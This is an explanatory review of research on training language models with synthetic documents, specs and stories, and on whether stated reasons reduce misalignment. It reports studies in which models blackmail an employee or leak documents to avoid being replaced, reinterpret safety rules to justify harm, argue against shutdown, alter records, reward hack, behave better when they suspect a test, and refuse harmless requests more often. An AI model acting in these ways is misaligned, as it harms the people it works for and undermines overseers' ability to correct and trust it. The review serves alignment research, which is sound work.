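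Since both copies trained on the same conversations, the difference must come from the documents. A reason in training text can therefore influence which of several values a model learns from the same behaviour. But this experiment compares one reason with another, so it doesn't show how a model would generalise after training on documents that listed the same preferences without explaining them.

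Li and colleagues also trained some copies on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese conversations. These copies generalised less well than those trained on both the documents and the conversations. Training on the conversations therefore strengthened the models' preferences about transport or economic policy, which are related to cheese only through the value in the documents.

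### The same problem in numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, can illustrate why more conversations of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. It is only an illustration, not a description of what happens inside the network. If $m$ is a possible motive and $D$ is the training text, then

$$P(m \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(D \mid m')\,P(m')}$$

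where $P(m)$ is the probability of the motive before the evidence and $P(D \mid m)$ is the probability of seeing this text if the motive is the true one.

Suppose affordability and pro-American values each start with a probability of 0.2, and a liking for just these cheeses starts with 0.6. All three motives make the cheese conversations equally likely, so $P(D \mid m)$ cancels out and the probabilities stay as they were. This is true of ten conversations and of ten thousand. Now suppose the model also reads documents that are ten times as likely if the motive is affordability as they are under either alternative. The probability of affordability becomes

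$$\frac{10 \times 0.2}{10 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.6} = \frac{2}{2.8} \approx 0.71$$

| Motive | At the start | After the conversations | After the documents as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Pro-American values | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Only these cheeses | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

If the documents favoured pro-American values by the same ratio, the first two entries in the last column would swap. To raise either value to 0.95, the documents would have to favour it by 76 to one.

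A developer could also add conversations that separate the motives, such as one where the assistant chooses a cheap French cheese over an expensive American one. This works when the developer has thought of the competing motive and can write an example where it leads to a different choice. That is harder for a trait like honesty, where the unwanted motives might include fear of getting caught, a wish to please, or a habit that holds only in short conversations.

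The illustration implies that the cheese conversations add nothing once the model has read the documents, but Li and colleagues found that the conversations helped. A fourth possibility, that the assistant has no settled preferences, would account for this. Suppose this fourth possibility starts with a probability of 0.5 and the other three start with half their earlier probabilities. The documents alone then raise the probability of affordability to 0.53. If the conversations rule out the fourth possibility, the probability of affordability rises to 0.71. In this version, the conversations show that the assistant acts on some preference, and the documents indicate which one.

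### How a spec becomes documents

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, adapted the method for an experiment of their own and published their prompts, which show how a few pages of spec become thousands of documents. A language model first breaks the spec down into assertions. Applied to the invented library rule, this might look as follows:

1. The model divides the spec into broad domains, such as readers' privacy.
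2. It splits each domain into narrower topics, such as loan records, and copies out the passages of the spec that deal with each one.
3. It extracts assertions about the assistant from those passages, for example that it does not tell one reader what another has borrowed.

The model then proposed types of document, came up with specific documents of each type and wrote them, much as in Slocum and colleagues' procedure. The model was told to include the motives behind the assistant's behaviour if the spec gave any, and not to make any up. Without that instruction, a model writing about an unexplained rule could easily add its own reason, and documents meant to list rules would explain them instead. Khursheed and colleagues also had another model reject documents that gave the assistant a motive the spec didn't support or in which the assistant broke a rule. For each version of their spec,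 they trained on 25 million tokens, or about 13,000 to 14,300 documents.

### Results on agentic misalignment

Li and colleagues then tested whether the method could prevent harmful behaviour. They wrote a spec about how an AI should regard its own survival and goals. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about the parts of the model's existence that won't last.

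They trained Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B on documents about this spec, then on conversations in which an assistant follows it. Unlike the Llama models in the cheese experiment, the Qwen models had already learned to hold conversations before training on the documents. The researchers then ran the agentic misalignment evaluation, although each training conversation had only a single question and answer.

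For comparison, Li and colleagues trained other copies on the conversations alone. In one version, the assistant's answers included a chain of thought. They based this version on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. The table shows the average share of runs in which the models took a harmful action.

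| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and then conversations reduced misalignment much more than training on documents alone. It outperformed conversations alone by 43 percentage points on Qwen2.5 and by 7 points on Qwen3, where conversations alone had already removed most of the misalignment. On both models, documents followed by conversations without a chain of thought also did better than conversations alone with a chain of thought. This could be useful to developers who avoid training directly on the chain of thought so they can use it to monitor the model.

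These results show that training on documents about a spec can make later examples more effective. They don't show how much the reasons contributed, because the documents covered both rules and reasons, and the comparison models weren't trained on any such documents. They also don't show that the method beats deliberative alignment as a whole, because the comparison used only its supervised stage.

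### How many conversations the documents replace

The models trained on the documents also had more training text. To test whether more conversations would have worked just as well, Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every number of conversations.

With these documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a similar misalignment rate. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many without a chain of thought and about a tenth as many with one. The documents probably made less difference with a chain of thought because it already contains some of the reasoning they supply.

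These ratios leave out the documents. Dividing 41 million tokens among 80,000 conversations gives about 510 tokens each, which could easily be the length of a short question and answer with some reasoning. The method may therefore save little training text overall, but replacing conversations with documents could still help if good conversations are harder to produce.

The advantage disappeared in one case, when Qwen3-32B was trained on enough conversations. Conversations with a chain of thought eventually did about as well as documents followed by conversations, and both brought misalignment close to zero. Li and colleagues say this might mean that the method adds little when a model gets extensive training in reasoning. The evaluation can't show whether that is true when misalignment rates are so low. This part of the study also used only one training run per condition, compared with four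 for the main results.

### The case for reasons and the case for more rules

Developers disagree about how much a spec should explain. Some give the model clear rules to follow, while others try to develop values and judgement that it can apply in context. Li and colleagues say this disagreement is behind some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and that developers have mostly chosen between the two approaches by philosophical argument.

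The argument for explaining rules is that no list can anticipate every situation. A model that has learned why a rule exists may be able to work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't mention, like the marketing firm's request for the names of people who borrowed a guide to bankruptcy. Knowing the reason also helps the model interpret the rule's wording, by ruling out readings that would defeat the rule's purpose.

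The argument for more rules is that values can be too vague to determine what a model does. Suppose the police ask the library's assistant what a missing reader had borrowed. Concern for readers' privacy counts against answering, and concern for this reader's safety counts in favour. A model could answer or refuse and cite a good reason either way. A sub-rule that sends all police requests to the head librarian makes it much clearer what the model should do. People can also argue with the reasons given for a rule. If the assistant protects loan records because readers would be embarrassed, a user may claim that the reader has died and can no longer be embarrassed.

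The strength of each argument depends partly on facts about models. Sub-rules work well if most situations in use resemble the ones on the list, while reasons work well if the model applies them to the cases the developer had in mind. Li and colleagues' experiment with three specs addresses these questions directly.

### Three specs with the same five rules

The three specs share five core rules. One spec lists the rules without explanation, another adds the values and motives behind each rule, and the third expands each rule into many sub-rules. Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on documents about each spec, then on conversations that included a chain of thought.

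The amount of training text was the same for all three specs, but only the ones with reasons and with sub-rules matched in length. Comparing those two is therefore better controlled than comparing either with bare rules. Documents about the shorter, bare-rules spec probably repeated the same points more often because they had less material to draw on. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents help a model apply what it has learned, so some of the gain from adding either reasons or sub-rules could come from variety.

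Adding reasons and adding sub-rules each reduced misalignment compared with the rules alone. In their summary, Li and colleagues don't claim that reasons reduced it more than sub-rules did. Their error bars cover one standard error on either side of the average over four training runs, so even a visible gap between the two results could be due to chance. With four runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 standard errors on either side. If two error bars of equal length just touched, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the two specs worked equally well.

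The models differed more clearly in how they reasoned. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify a harmful action, which they call policy misuse. In the library, a model might reason that the rule forbids revealing what a reader has borrowed but not which shelf the book came from, and then tell a husband that his wife had been looking at the divorce shelf. The table shows how often policy misuse occurred.

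| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Adding reasons to the spec cut policy misuse by nine-tenths on Qwen2.5, while adding sub-rules cut it by two-fifths. Qwen3 had little misuse to begin with, and the two specs ended only two points apart. This comparison is the study's best evidence that reasons have an effect that an equal amount of additional detail does not.

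The library example suggests that explanations prevent misuse by making a rule harder to read narrowly. A sub-rule that covers titles, due dates and reservations doesn't mention shelves, so a model could treat them as an exception. But the reason for the rule, that readers stop borrowing if someone at home can find out, applies to shelves as much as to titles. The result is also evidence against the worry that reasons mainly give a model material for excuses, at least when nobody is arguing for an exception.

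Part of the fall in policy misuse may follow from the fall in misalignment, because a model that does less harm has less harm to justify. The sub-rules also match the reasons in length but not in moral content, and moral content might help by itself. The models may also have learned the reasons from the conversations as well as the documents. Li and colleagues say that the conversations had equal token counts across the three specs, but not that they were identical. The conversations included a chain of thought, which may well repeat the reasons if it was written to follow a spec that contains them. If so, the experiment measures the combined effect of explanations in documents and conversations. In the cheese experiment, by contrast, the conversations were the same for both models, so only the documents could make a difference.

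### A similar experiment that found little difference

Khursheed and colleagues compared reasons with bare rules in gpt-oss-20b, an openly released reasoning model from OpenAI, and reached a different conclusion. They trained it on three versions of a constitution with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer the American cheeses from Li and colleagues' experiment, and favour America.

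The versions differ mainly in the motive they give for following the rules. One states the rules without a reason. Another says the model must follow the rules solely because its constitution assigns them. Under this version, the model must follow a rule just as strictly when it cannot see the rule's purpose, and must leave arguments for exceptions to OpenAI. The last version derives the other four rules from loyalty to America. For instance, it says the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on other countries trusting American AI.

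Each model was trained on its documents, then on 5,104 questions with answers. About 40% of the questions were about the constitution, and the rest were about mathematics and code. Each model then went through a round of RL in which another model rewarded answers that were helpful and followed the constitution.

The models that were given reasons learned them well enough to state them. When asked why they had recommended IBM over the Japanese company Fujitsu, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with value-based rules cited benefits to America. The model with bare rules mostly gave other explanations. In one case it explained its preference for Monterey Jack by describing the cheese as mild and good for melting, although its constitution rules out taste and texture as grounds for a preference. A model that learns a rule without a reason may supply its own when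 asked, possibly one the developer would not accept.

However, a model's ability to give a reason is weak evidence that the reason guides its behaviour. Both constitutions with a motive include a section on what to say when someone asks why, and the RL stage rewarded the models for following it. The agentic misalignment evaluation is a better test. Khursheed and colleagues ran a slightly modified version of it with 36 prompts, each sampled 20 times.

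| Model | Runs with a harmful action |
|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% |
| Bare rules | 6.5% |
| Rules assigned by the constitution | 9.6% |
| Rules grounded in loyalty to America | 3.7% |

The models with bare and assigned rules did harm more often than the original model, by a margin larger than chance would readily explain. For the model with value-based rules, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Showing that the reason protected this model from a side effect of training would require a direct comparison between the trained models. Each constitution also had only one training run, and another run might have given a noticeably different rate. Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the motive made little difference on this and their other evaluations.

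They also used RL to put more pressure on the rule against harm, rewarding the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. All three models came to answer such requests at similar rates, and arguments that the rule did not apply were about equally common in their chains of thought. These arguments look much like the policy misuse that reasons nearly eliminated in Li and colleagues' experiment. But the training in that experiment did not reward breaking the rules, so the two results may only show that reasons do not protect a rule when training directly rewards breaking it.

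### Why the two experiments may disagree

The original gpt-oss-20b took harmful actions in only 2.4% of runs, which left almost no room for improvement. The Qwen models in Li and colleagues' study started above 50%. An effect that removes much of the misbehaviour in those models could be too small to detect in gpt-oss-20b.

The two documents also give different kinds of reasons. Li and colleagues' spec on self-preservation explains why an AI shouldn't let fear of replacement influence its judgement, and the evaluation tests whether it does. Khursheed and colleagues' constitution has no rule about replacement, and its reasons concern national advantage. Those reasons have little bearing on whether an email agent should leak documents to save itself. They might even favour harm in some versions of the scenario, because the agent's assigned goal is to serve American interests. Their experiment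 therefore tests one unusual reason, and a more relevant one might have worked better.

The constitutions also differ in more than their reasons. The version with bare rules is much shorter than the other two. The version with assigned rules lists what each rule includes, such as stating guesses as guesses, while the version based on loyalty to America has no such lists. Comparing assigned rules with value-based rules is therefore partly a comparison of sub-rules with reasons, but their lengths aren't matched. All three models trained on the same amount of document text, as in Li and colleagues' study.

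One result suggests that the value did spread beyond the rules. Khursheed and colleagues asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 25 times each. A judge model marked 74 of the 200 answers from the model with value-based rules as politically sensitive, compared with 36 from the model with bare rules. Both constitutions tell the model to favour America, but only the value-based one bases everything else on this. The researchers consider the judge too strict about such answers, and each model was again trained only once. But the pattern fits the cheese experiment, where a reason also affected behaviour on subjects that the rules didn't mention. A developer who adds a reason to a spec should expect the model to apply it elsewhere, including where the developer doesn't want it to.

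### How much any additional text helps

An experiment on a simpler task shows why controlling for length is important. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how natural, comprehensive and relevant the responses were. They trained some copies on the ratings alone and others on the ratings with written explanations. An explanation might be that a response sounds unnatural because it repeats phrases and doesn't match the user's tone.

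The researchers made 18 comparisons, one for each combination of six collections of conversations and three qualities to rate. Each comparison used 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing. The models trained with explanations predicted the ratings better in all 18. The researchers scored only the predicted ratings, so skill at writing explanations did not count toward the results.

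Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random sequences of words drawn from a similar vocabulary. Models trained on these sequences did better than models trained on ratings alone, but worse than models trained on the real explanations. Some of the benefit therefore came from having more text to predict, or from the vocabulary in it. Shah and colleagues suggest that the additional text acts as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the training examples too closely. Models trained on ratings alone often started to do worse on new conversations after one pass through the data, while those trained with explanations stayed stable.

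Shah and colleagues also compared explanations of why a response deserved its rating with explanations of how confident one could be in the rating. Both kinds worked about equally well, and combining them made little difference. The researchers think this may be because the two kinds share much of their language and reasoning.

Rating conversations is a narrow task, and these results may not carry over to values or safety. But they show that a gain over bare labels does not prove that a model has learned from the reasons. A similar control for specs would be to pair each rule with another rule's reason, or to shuffle the words of its own reason.

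### The missing experiment on facts

There seems to be no comparable published experiment on facts, in which reasons for a factual claim are added or removed while the claim and the length of the text stay fixed. Slocum and colleagues came closest, but they did not separately measure the effect of the corroborating reasoning in their documents. They also note that they studied isolated facts, while safety applications may require larger systems of connected beliefs, or beliefs about what is right. Reasons might matter more in those cases, because they help connect one belief to others.

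The cake temperature example could be turned into a suitable test. One set of documents would state that cakes bake best at 450°F and explain that the heat sets the crust quickly. A second set would make the claim in the same words and equally often, but fill the remaining space with text about cakes that doesn't support it, such as the history of cake tins. A third set would pair the claim with reasons for a different claim about baking. Researchers could train a model on each set, ask each model to plan a bakery's schedule, and see whether it keeps to the claim when a user objects.

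Results for factual claims could differ from those for rules. The date of an event has few consequences for a model to derive, so a reason may add little. The claim about cakes affects oven design, baking times and safety advice, and a model that has learned the supposed reason for the temperature might handle those topics better. A reason could also make a false claim easier to reject. If the model has already learned that high heat burns the outside of a cake before the middle is done, an explanation about the crust conflicts with something specific it has learned.

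## Example answers and stories that state their reasons

Developers can also put reasons into the examples of good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tried this after Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in the agentic misalignment evaluation. They came to blame a gap in the safety training, after also considering whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Most of the safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

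### Transcripts that decline a harmful option

Their first attempt to close this gap used data very similar to the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI system. The researchers collected the model's responses, had a judge model discard those where the assistant took the harmful option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Although these all showed the right choice, the average misalignment rate over the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%.

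*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), from another group, reports a similar limit on filtering in Llama 3.3 70B. Training on synthetic transcripts of tool use made the model more likely to leak information in the same family of scenarios, and filtering the transcripts did not meaningfully lower the rate of leaks.

Kutasov and colleagues then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the text that sets up the assistant's role before the user writes. They deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully, oppose deception, admit uncertainty, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The researchers again kept only transcripts with the harmless choice. The model therefore trained on ordinary prompts followed by responses that discussed ethics at greater length,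 in text addressed to the user.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, harmful choices removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses generated with the best instruction | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

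In one published excerpt generated with the instruction, an assistant that could falsify performance data lists its ethical obligations, notes that changing the data would be falsification, and decides to object to an unfair metric through proper channels. In another generated without it, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats writes mostly about the repair work and its competition with a rival system. But it also refuses to sabotage the rival, because that would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. The experiment therefore compares responses with more and less ethical reasoning, and doesn't test choices stated without any reasons.

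### What else the instruction changed

The instruction may have helped in ways that have little to do with explanation. The transcripts generated without it show what the model already tended to write when it behaved well, so training on them had little to correct. The instruction produced responses the model would rarely have written otherwise, and a model might learn more from such responses even if they explained nothing.

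Kutasov and colleagues' best instruction also contained values. It told the model to oppose deception and defer to people, which is directly relevant to blackmail and sabotage. The trained model could have learned these values from what the assistant did, such as reporting a problem instead of secretly fixing it, as well as from its explanations. Khursheed and colleagues used the same technique, which they call context distillation, to train a model to act as if its constitution were in the prompt when it wasn't.

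Changing the prompt can also reduce misalignment, even when the reasons in the responses stay the same. Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals before well-behaved responses in training, and the misalignment rate fell further. The model may have learned to behave well despite a prompt that encouraged the opposite.

A more direct test would be to delete the explanations from the transcripts behind the 3% result, keep the actions, and add neutral text to preserve the length. If a model trained on the edited transcripts went back to about 15%, the explanations would account for most of the improvement. The published comparisons don't include this test, so they support training on responses with more ethical reasoning but don't show that the reasoning itself caused the improvement.

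### Advice on someone else's dilemma

A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn to pass it without behaving better elsewhere. The models trained on the test-like scenarios did not improve on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset of conversations they call "difficult advice". The user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, while the assistant only gives advice.

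In one example, the user designs cyber defences for a regional power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, but attacks now move faster than they can respond. The user asks how far to raise the threshold for automated action. Claude declines to recommend a number because the decision requires knowledge of the grid and should involve the people responsible for it. It suggests letting software take easily reversible measures immediately, while people approve anything that could seriously disrupt the power supply.

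The procedure for writing such conversations has six steps:

1. Break the constitution into small sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve it, for instance by cutting background that a real person wouldn't give.
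5. Generate an answer with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment. That result is better evidence of a general change than the honeypot score alone.

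The advice conversations differ from the honeypots more in form than in subject. The researchers began the procedure by describing the problem they wanted to fix, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests, and asking for relevant principles from the constitution. The power grid example is about how much authority to give automated systems. The result therefore shows that a model can apply lessons from giving advice to its own actions, but not necessarily that it can apply them to an unrelated moral problem.

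Kutasov and colleagues take their results to mean that reasons matter more than actions. The advice data partly supports this, because the model's actions improved even though the assistant in the training data took none. The researchers also published an example of the trained model's reasoning about Kyle, the employee about to wipe the system. The model considered five options, rejected blackmail as coercion to ensure its own survival, and noted that the company's leadership had approved the wipe. A model without this training might instead call blackmail an ethical grey area and go ahead because its goal was too important. The trained model's reasoning looks like the kind of weighing that the advice data demonstrates.

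But the advice data always contains recommendations as well as reasons, and no comparison used the same recommendations without the reasons. The ablation of the final rewrite doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either, because the rewrite could change much more than them. Still, without the rewrite the misalignment rate was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. The answers before the rewrite already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and they presumably gave some reasons, since advice usually does. So merely including an explanation doesn't seem to be enough to reduce misalignment much.

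### Documents about the constitution

The researchers next tried to teach the constitution more directly, through synthetic documents. Anthropic describes the constitution as explaining in detail Claude's intended values and the reasons for them, so documents about it can convey both. Claude wrote the documents using much the same procedure as in Slocum and colleagues' study. The researchers wanted some documents to be neutral or critical, as real writing about the constitution would be.

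To test whether documents were the right format, Kutasov and colleagues also turned each document into a conversation. Claude invented a user question, and the assistant's answer was the document, lightly rephrased. Because the content was nearly the same, this comparison isolates the effect of format better than the earlier ones isolate the effect of reasoning. Models trained on documents did better on tests of recalling the constitution and not making things up about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

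The researchers suggest that models learn facts from documents during pretraining, and learn from conversations mainly how to use those facts. A conversation about an unfamiliar constitution could teach a model that the stated facts are true, or that assistants make things up when asked about the constitution. The researchers say they do not fully understand why documents work better than conversations.

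The clear advantage of documents here was in knowledge of the constitution. Wu and colleagues measured how the model reacted to situations, and found that first-person reactions changed it more when they were its own replies than when they appeared on a worksheet, so the two results need not conflict. A developer may therefore want documents to teach the content of a spec and conversations to teach the model to act on it, which is also how Li and colleagues combined them.

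The researchers tried documents that simply described Claude, or AIs in general, as following the constitution. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think open discussion helps a model explore the details instead of treating the constitution as a list of orders. This fits the idea that reasons help, but they also credit the variety of formats and did not test the two separately.

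A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, which is some evidence against this. But these models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, so more training could have improved both recall and behaviour without one causing the other. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so.

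### Stories that narrate a character's motives

Stories can describe the thoughts and feelings behind an AI character's actions as well as the actions themselves. In an early experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave a base model the constitution and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that followed the constitution. A model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat examples showed substantially less misalignment on the honeypots than one trained on the chat examples alone.

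A later set of about 12,000 stories drew on ideas about good mental health. The characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration often included their inner monologue. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in honeypot tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories did not target the situations in the tests, and many were about ordinary conversations with users.

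Training on a large mixture of constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 22%, which was an average over three scenarios for a finished model. The method also takes a lot of text. One set of over 300 million tokens, more than a hundred times the size of the advice data, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at about 350 million tokens, the largest size tested.

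It is not clear how much the narrated motives contributed. Suppose that in a story, an AI that runs a greenhouse learns that another system will replace it on Monday and spends the weekend writing notes for its successor. One version might add that the AI cares more about the seedlings than about who waters them, while another describes only what it does. Kutasov and colleagues did not compare stories that differed in this way. They say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. That would fit their theory that the model had learned to expect bad behaviour from AI characters in science fiction, since a story about a well-behaved AI could change this expectation with or without an explanation.

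### Smaller experiments with closer controls

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the same idea with small models and simple behaviours. They first trained Qwen3-4B on 150 easy maths problems whose solutions ended with the answer in a box. They wanted to know whether the model would also box its answers to other questions, such as what gift to buy. In some versions of the data, they put the same sentence before every solution.

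| Sentence before each training solution | Boxed answers to non-maths questions |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other filler sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The researchers call the statement about boxing a deliberately minimal reason. By this report's definition, it is a bare assertion, because it describes what the model always does but not why. The experiment shows that stating a general rule next to examples can greatly extend their effect. It also shows the need for neutral text as a control, since a sentence that never mentioned boxes produced much of the effect. The researchers can't fully explain this, but they suspect that the words "set of problems" make the model more likely to treat any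 question as needing a formatted answer.

The boxing experiment also suggests how explanations in training answers could affect behaviour. A model trained to write that it boxes its answers, but not trained on the boxed answers themselves, still boxed them 97.4% of the time. After writing the statement, it tended to continue consistently with it. Similarly, a model trained on answers that discuss ethics might start discussing ethics in a honeypot and then choose an action that fits the discussion.

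To study a richer behaviour, de la Fuente and Conmy used questions that bear on animal welfare. GPT-4.1 wrote answers, then rewrote them to make the moral reasons more explicit. It also wrote a version that kept the recommendations but gave practical reasons instead. For example, when a user asks whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside, every version recommends moving it. The moral reason is that the spider may have experiences that matter, and the practical reason is that moving it avoids a mess. Qwen3.5-4B expressed more concern for animals after training on the moral versions than after training on the practical one.

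This is a cleaner comparison than those in the Anthropic study, because the questions and recommendations stay the same and the answers are similarly detailed. But it compares moral reasons with practical ones and has no version without reasons. The judge also scored how much concern for animals the answers expressed, which GPT-4.1 had removed from the practical version. A model could score highly by repeating moral language without recommending anything different. Testing whether it would choose a more expensive product to spare animals would reveal more about its behaviour.

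Explanations can also strengthen unwanted behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on answers in which an assistant argues against being shut down. In 36 simulated conversations, the model resisted shutdown most when the training answers were most explicit about what the assistant would lose. The answers without these personal stakes still argued that a shutdown would disrupt users, so this experiment also compares kinds of reason rather than reasons with bare assertions.

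The results also depended on which model wrote the explanations. Qwen3.5-4B showed the intended trait more strongly when trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites than on its own rewrites of the same answers, but its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell more. In a follow-up, models trained on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 57% and 60% on GPQA, compared with 67% to 69% for those trained on their own rewrites and at least 73% for the original model. In the advice experiment, Sonnet 4 was trained on data it wrote itself, which may have avoided some of this loss.

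### A control without the constitution's values

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) adapted the advice and story data to test whether the constitution's content mattered. Claude Opus 5 wrote one set of about 18,000 documents from Claude's constitution and another from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical values. Each set had about 45 million tokens, and the procedures were almost identical. The researchers used each set to train a small addition to an otherwise unchanged model, mainly Qwen3.5-4B.

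They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. Training on the constitution set made the model more resistant, although the data contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. The careful-work set made it less resistant. The constitution set also almost eliminated leaking in agentic misalignment scenarios.

This control rules out some explanations that remain open in the Anthropic study. More training, longer answers or a thoughtful style can't account for the improvement against jailbreaks, because the careful-work data should have provided those too. That data probably also included reasons for working carefully, so giving reasons on just any subject doesn't seem to be enough. But the constitution set contained both values and the reasons for them, and separating their effects would require a third set that stated the same values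 without reasons. The work is also not fully independent of Anthropic, since Lowet did it in the company's fellows programme.

The researchers strengthened the defence by subtracting the effect of the careful-work training from that of the constitution training. Against attacks spread over several messages, this doubled the improvement from about 15 to 30 percentage points. But it also raised the rate at which the model refused harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, which a test that counts only harmful answers would not detect.

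Khursheed and colleagues compared rules with and without a motive, which comes closer to separating reasons from values. They found little difference, but the value they tested was loyalty to America, so the result may not hold when the reasons are ethical.

### What Anthropic reports about released models

Anthropic has used these methods in models it released. In a shorter account of the research, Kutasov and colleagues report that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the agentic misalignment evaluation. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

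Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, so their scores are weaker evidence of general improvement. Kutasov and colleagues say that this training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but that the model still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Anthropic didn't train Opus 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, so its score of 0% is more informative. That score still doesn't show what the explanations contributed, because Anthropic had also changed the RL environments, rewards and other training data.

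Recent models may also recognise the test, since their training data could include descriptions of Anthropic's scenarios. In their own experiments, the researchers used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios. In Anthropic's original study, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real.

The blackmail scenarios also cover only a small part of what can go wrong. In later simulated deployments, Anthropic found other failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change, or mislabelled a transcript. Khursheed and colleagues also mention a recent incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

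## Whether the effects survive later training

Most experiments so far tested a model soon after it had learned from the documents or conversations. Developers would normally keep training the model, for instance to write code or solve mathematics problems, and this can undo what it learned earlier. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, further training removed or greatly weakened most effects of their documents about reward hacking. Researchers have tried later training that rewards the behaviour the documents teach, training that is unrelated to it, and training that rewards the opposite, with very different results.

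### Later training that rewards the same behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller line of models:

1. The first trained only on general examples, mostly mathematics and coding, with a small amount of safety data.
2. The second trained on documents about the constitution, then on the same general examples.
3. The third trained on the documents, then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour.
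4. The fourth trained on the documents, then on high-quality answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs.

They then ran RL on all four versions in environments that reward harmless behaviour. During the runs they repeatedly tested the models on the agentic misalignment scenarios, questions about the constitution, and a light version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. The first version also became better behaved during RL, but it didn't catch up. The researchers conclude that training on the documents complements RL and produces a better final model.

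The first two versions give the clearest test of the documents because both had the same later training. However, the first version skipped the document stage instead of training on the same amount of unrelated text. No version was trained on the high-quality examples without the documents, so the runs can't show whether the examples' effect would have lasted without the documents. RL made the models better at recalling the constitution but not at answering open-ended questions about values, and the researchers don't know why.

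These were favourable conditions, since the constitution and the RL rewards both favoured harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

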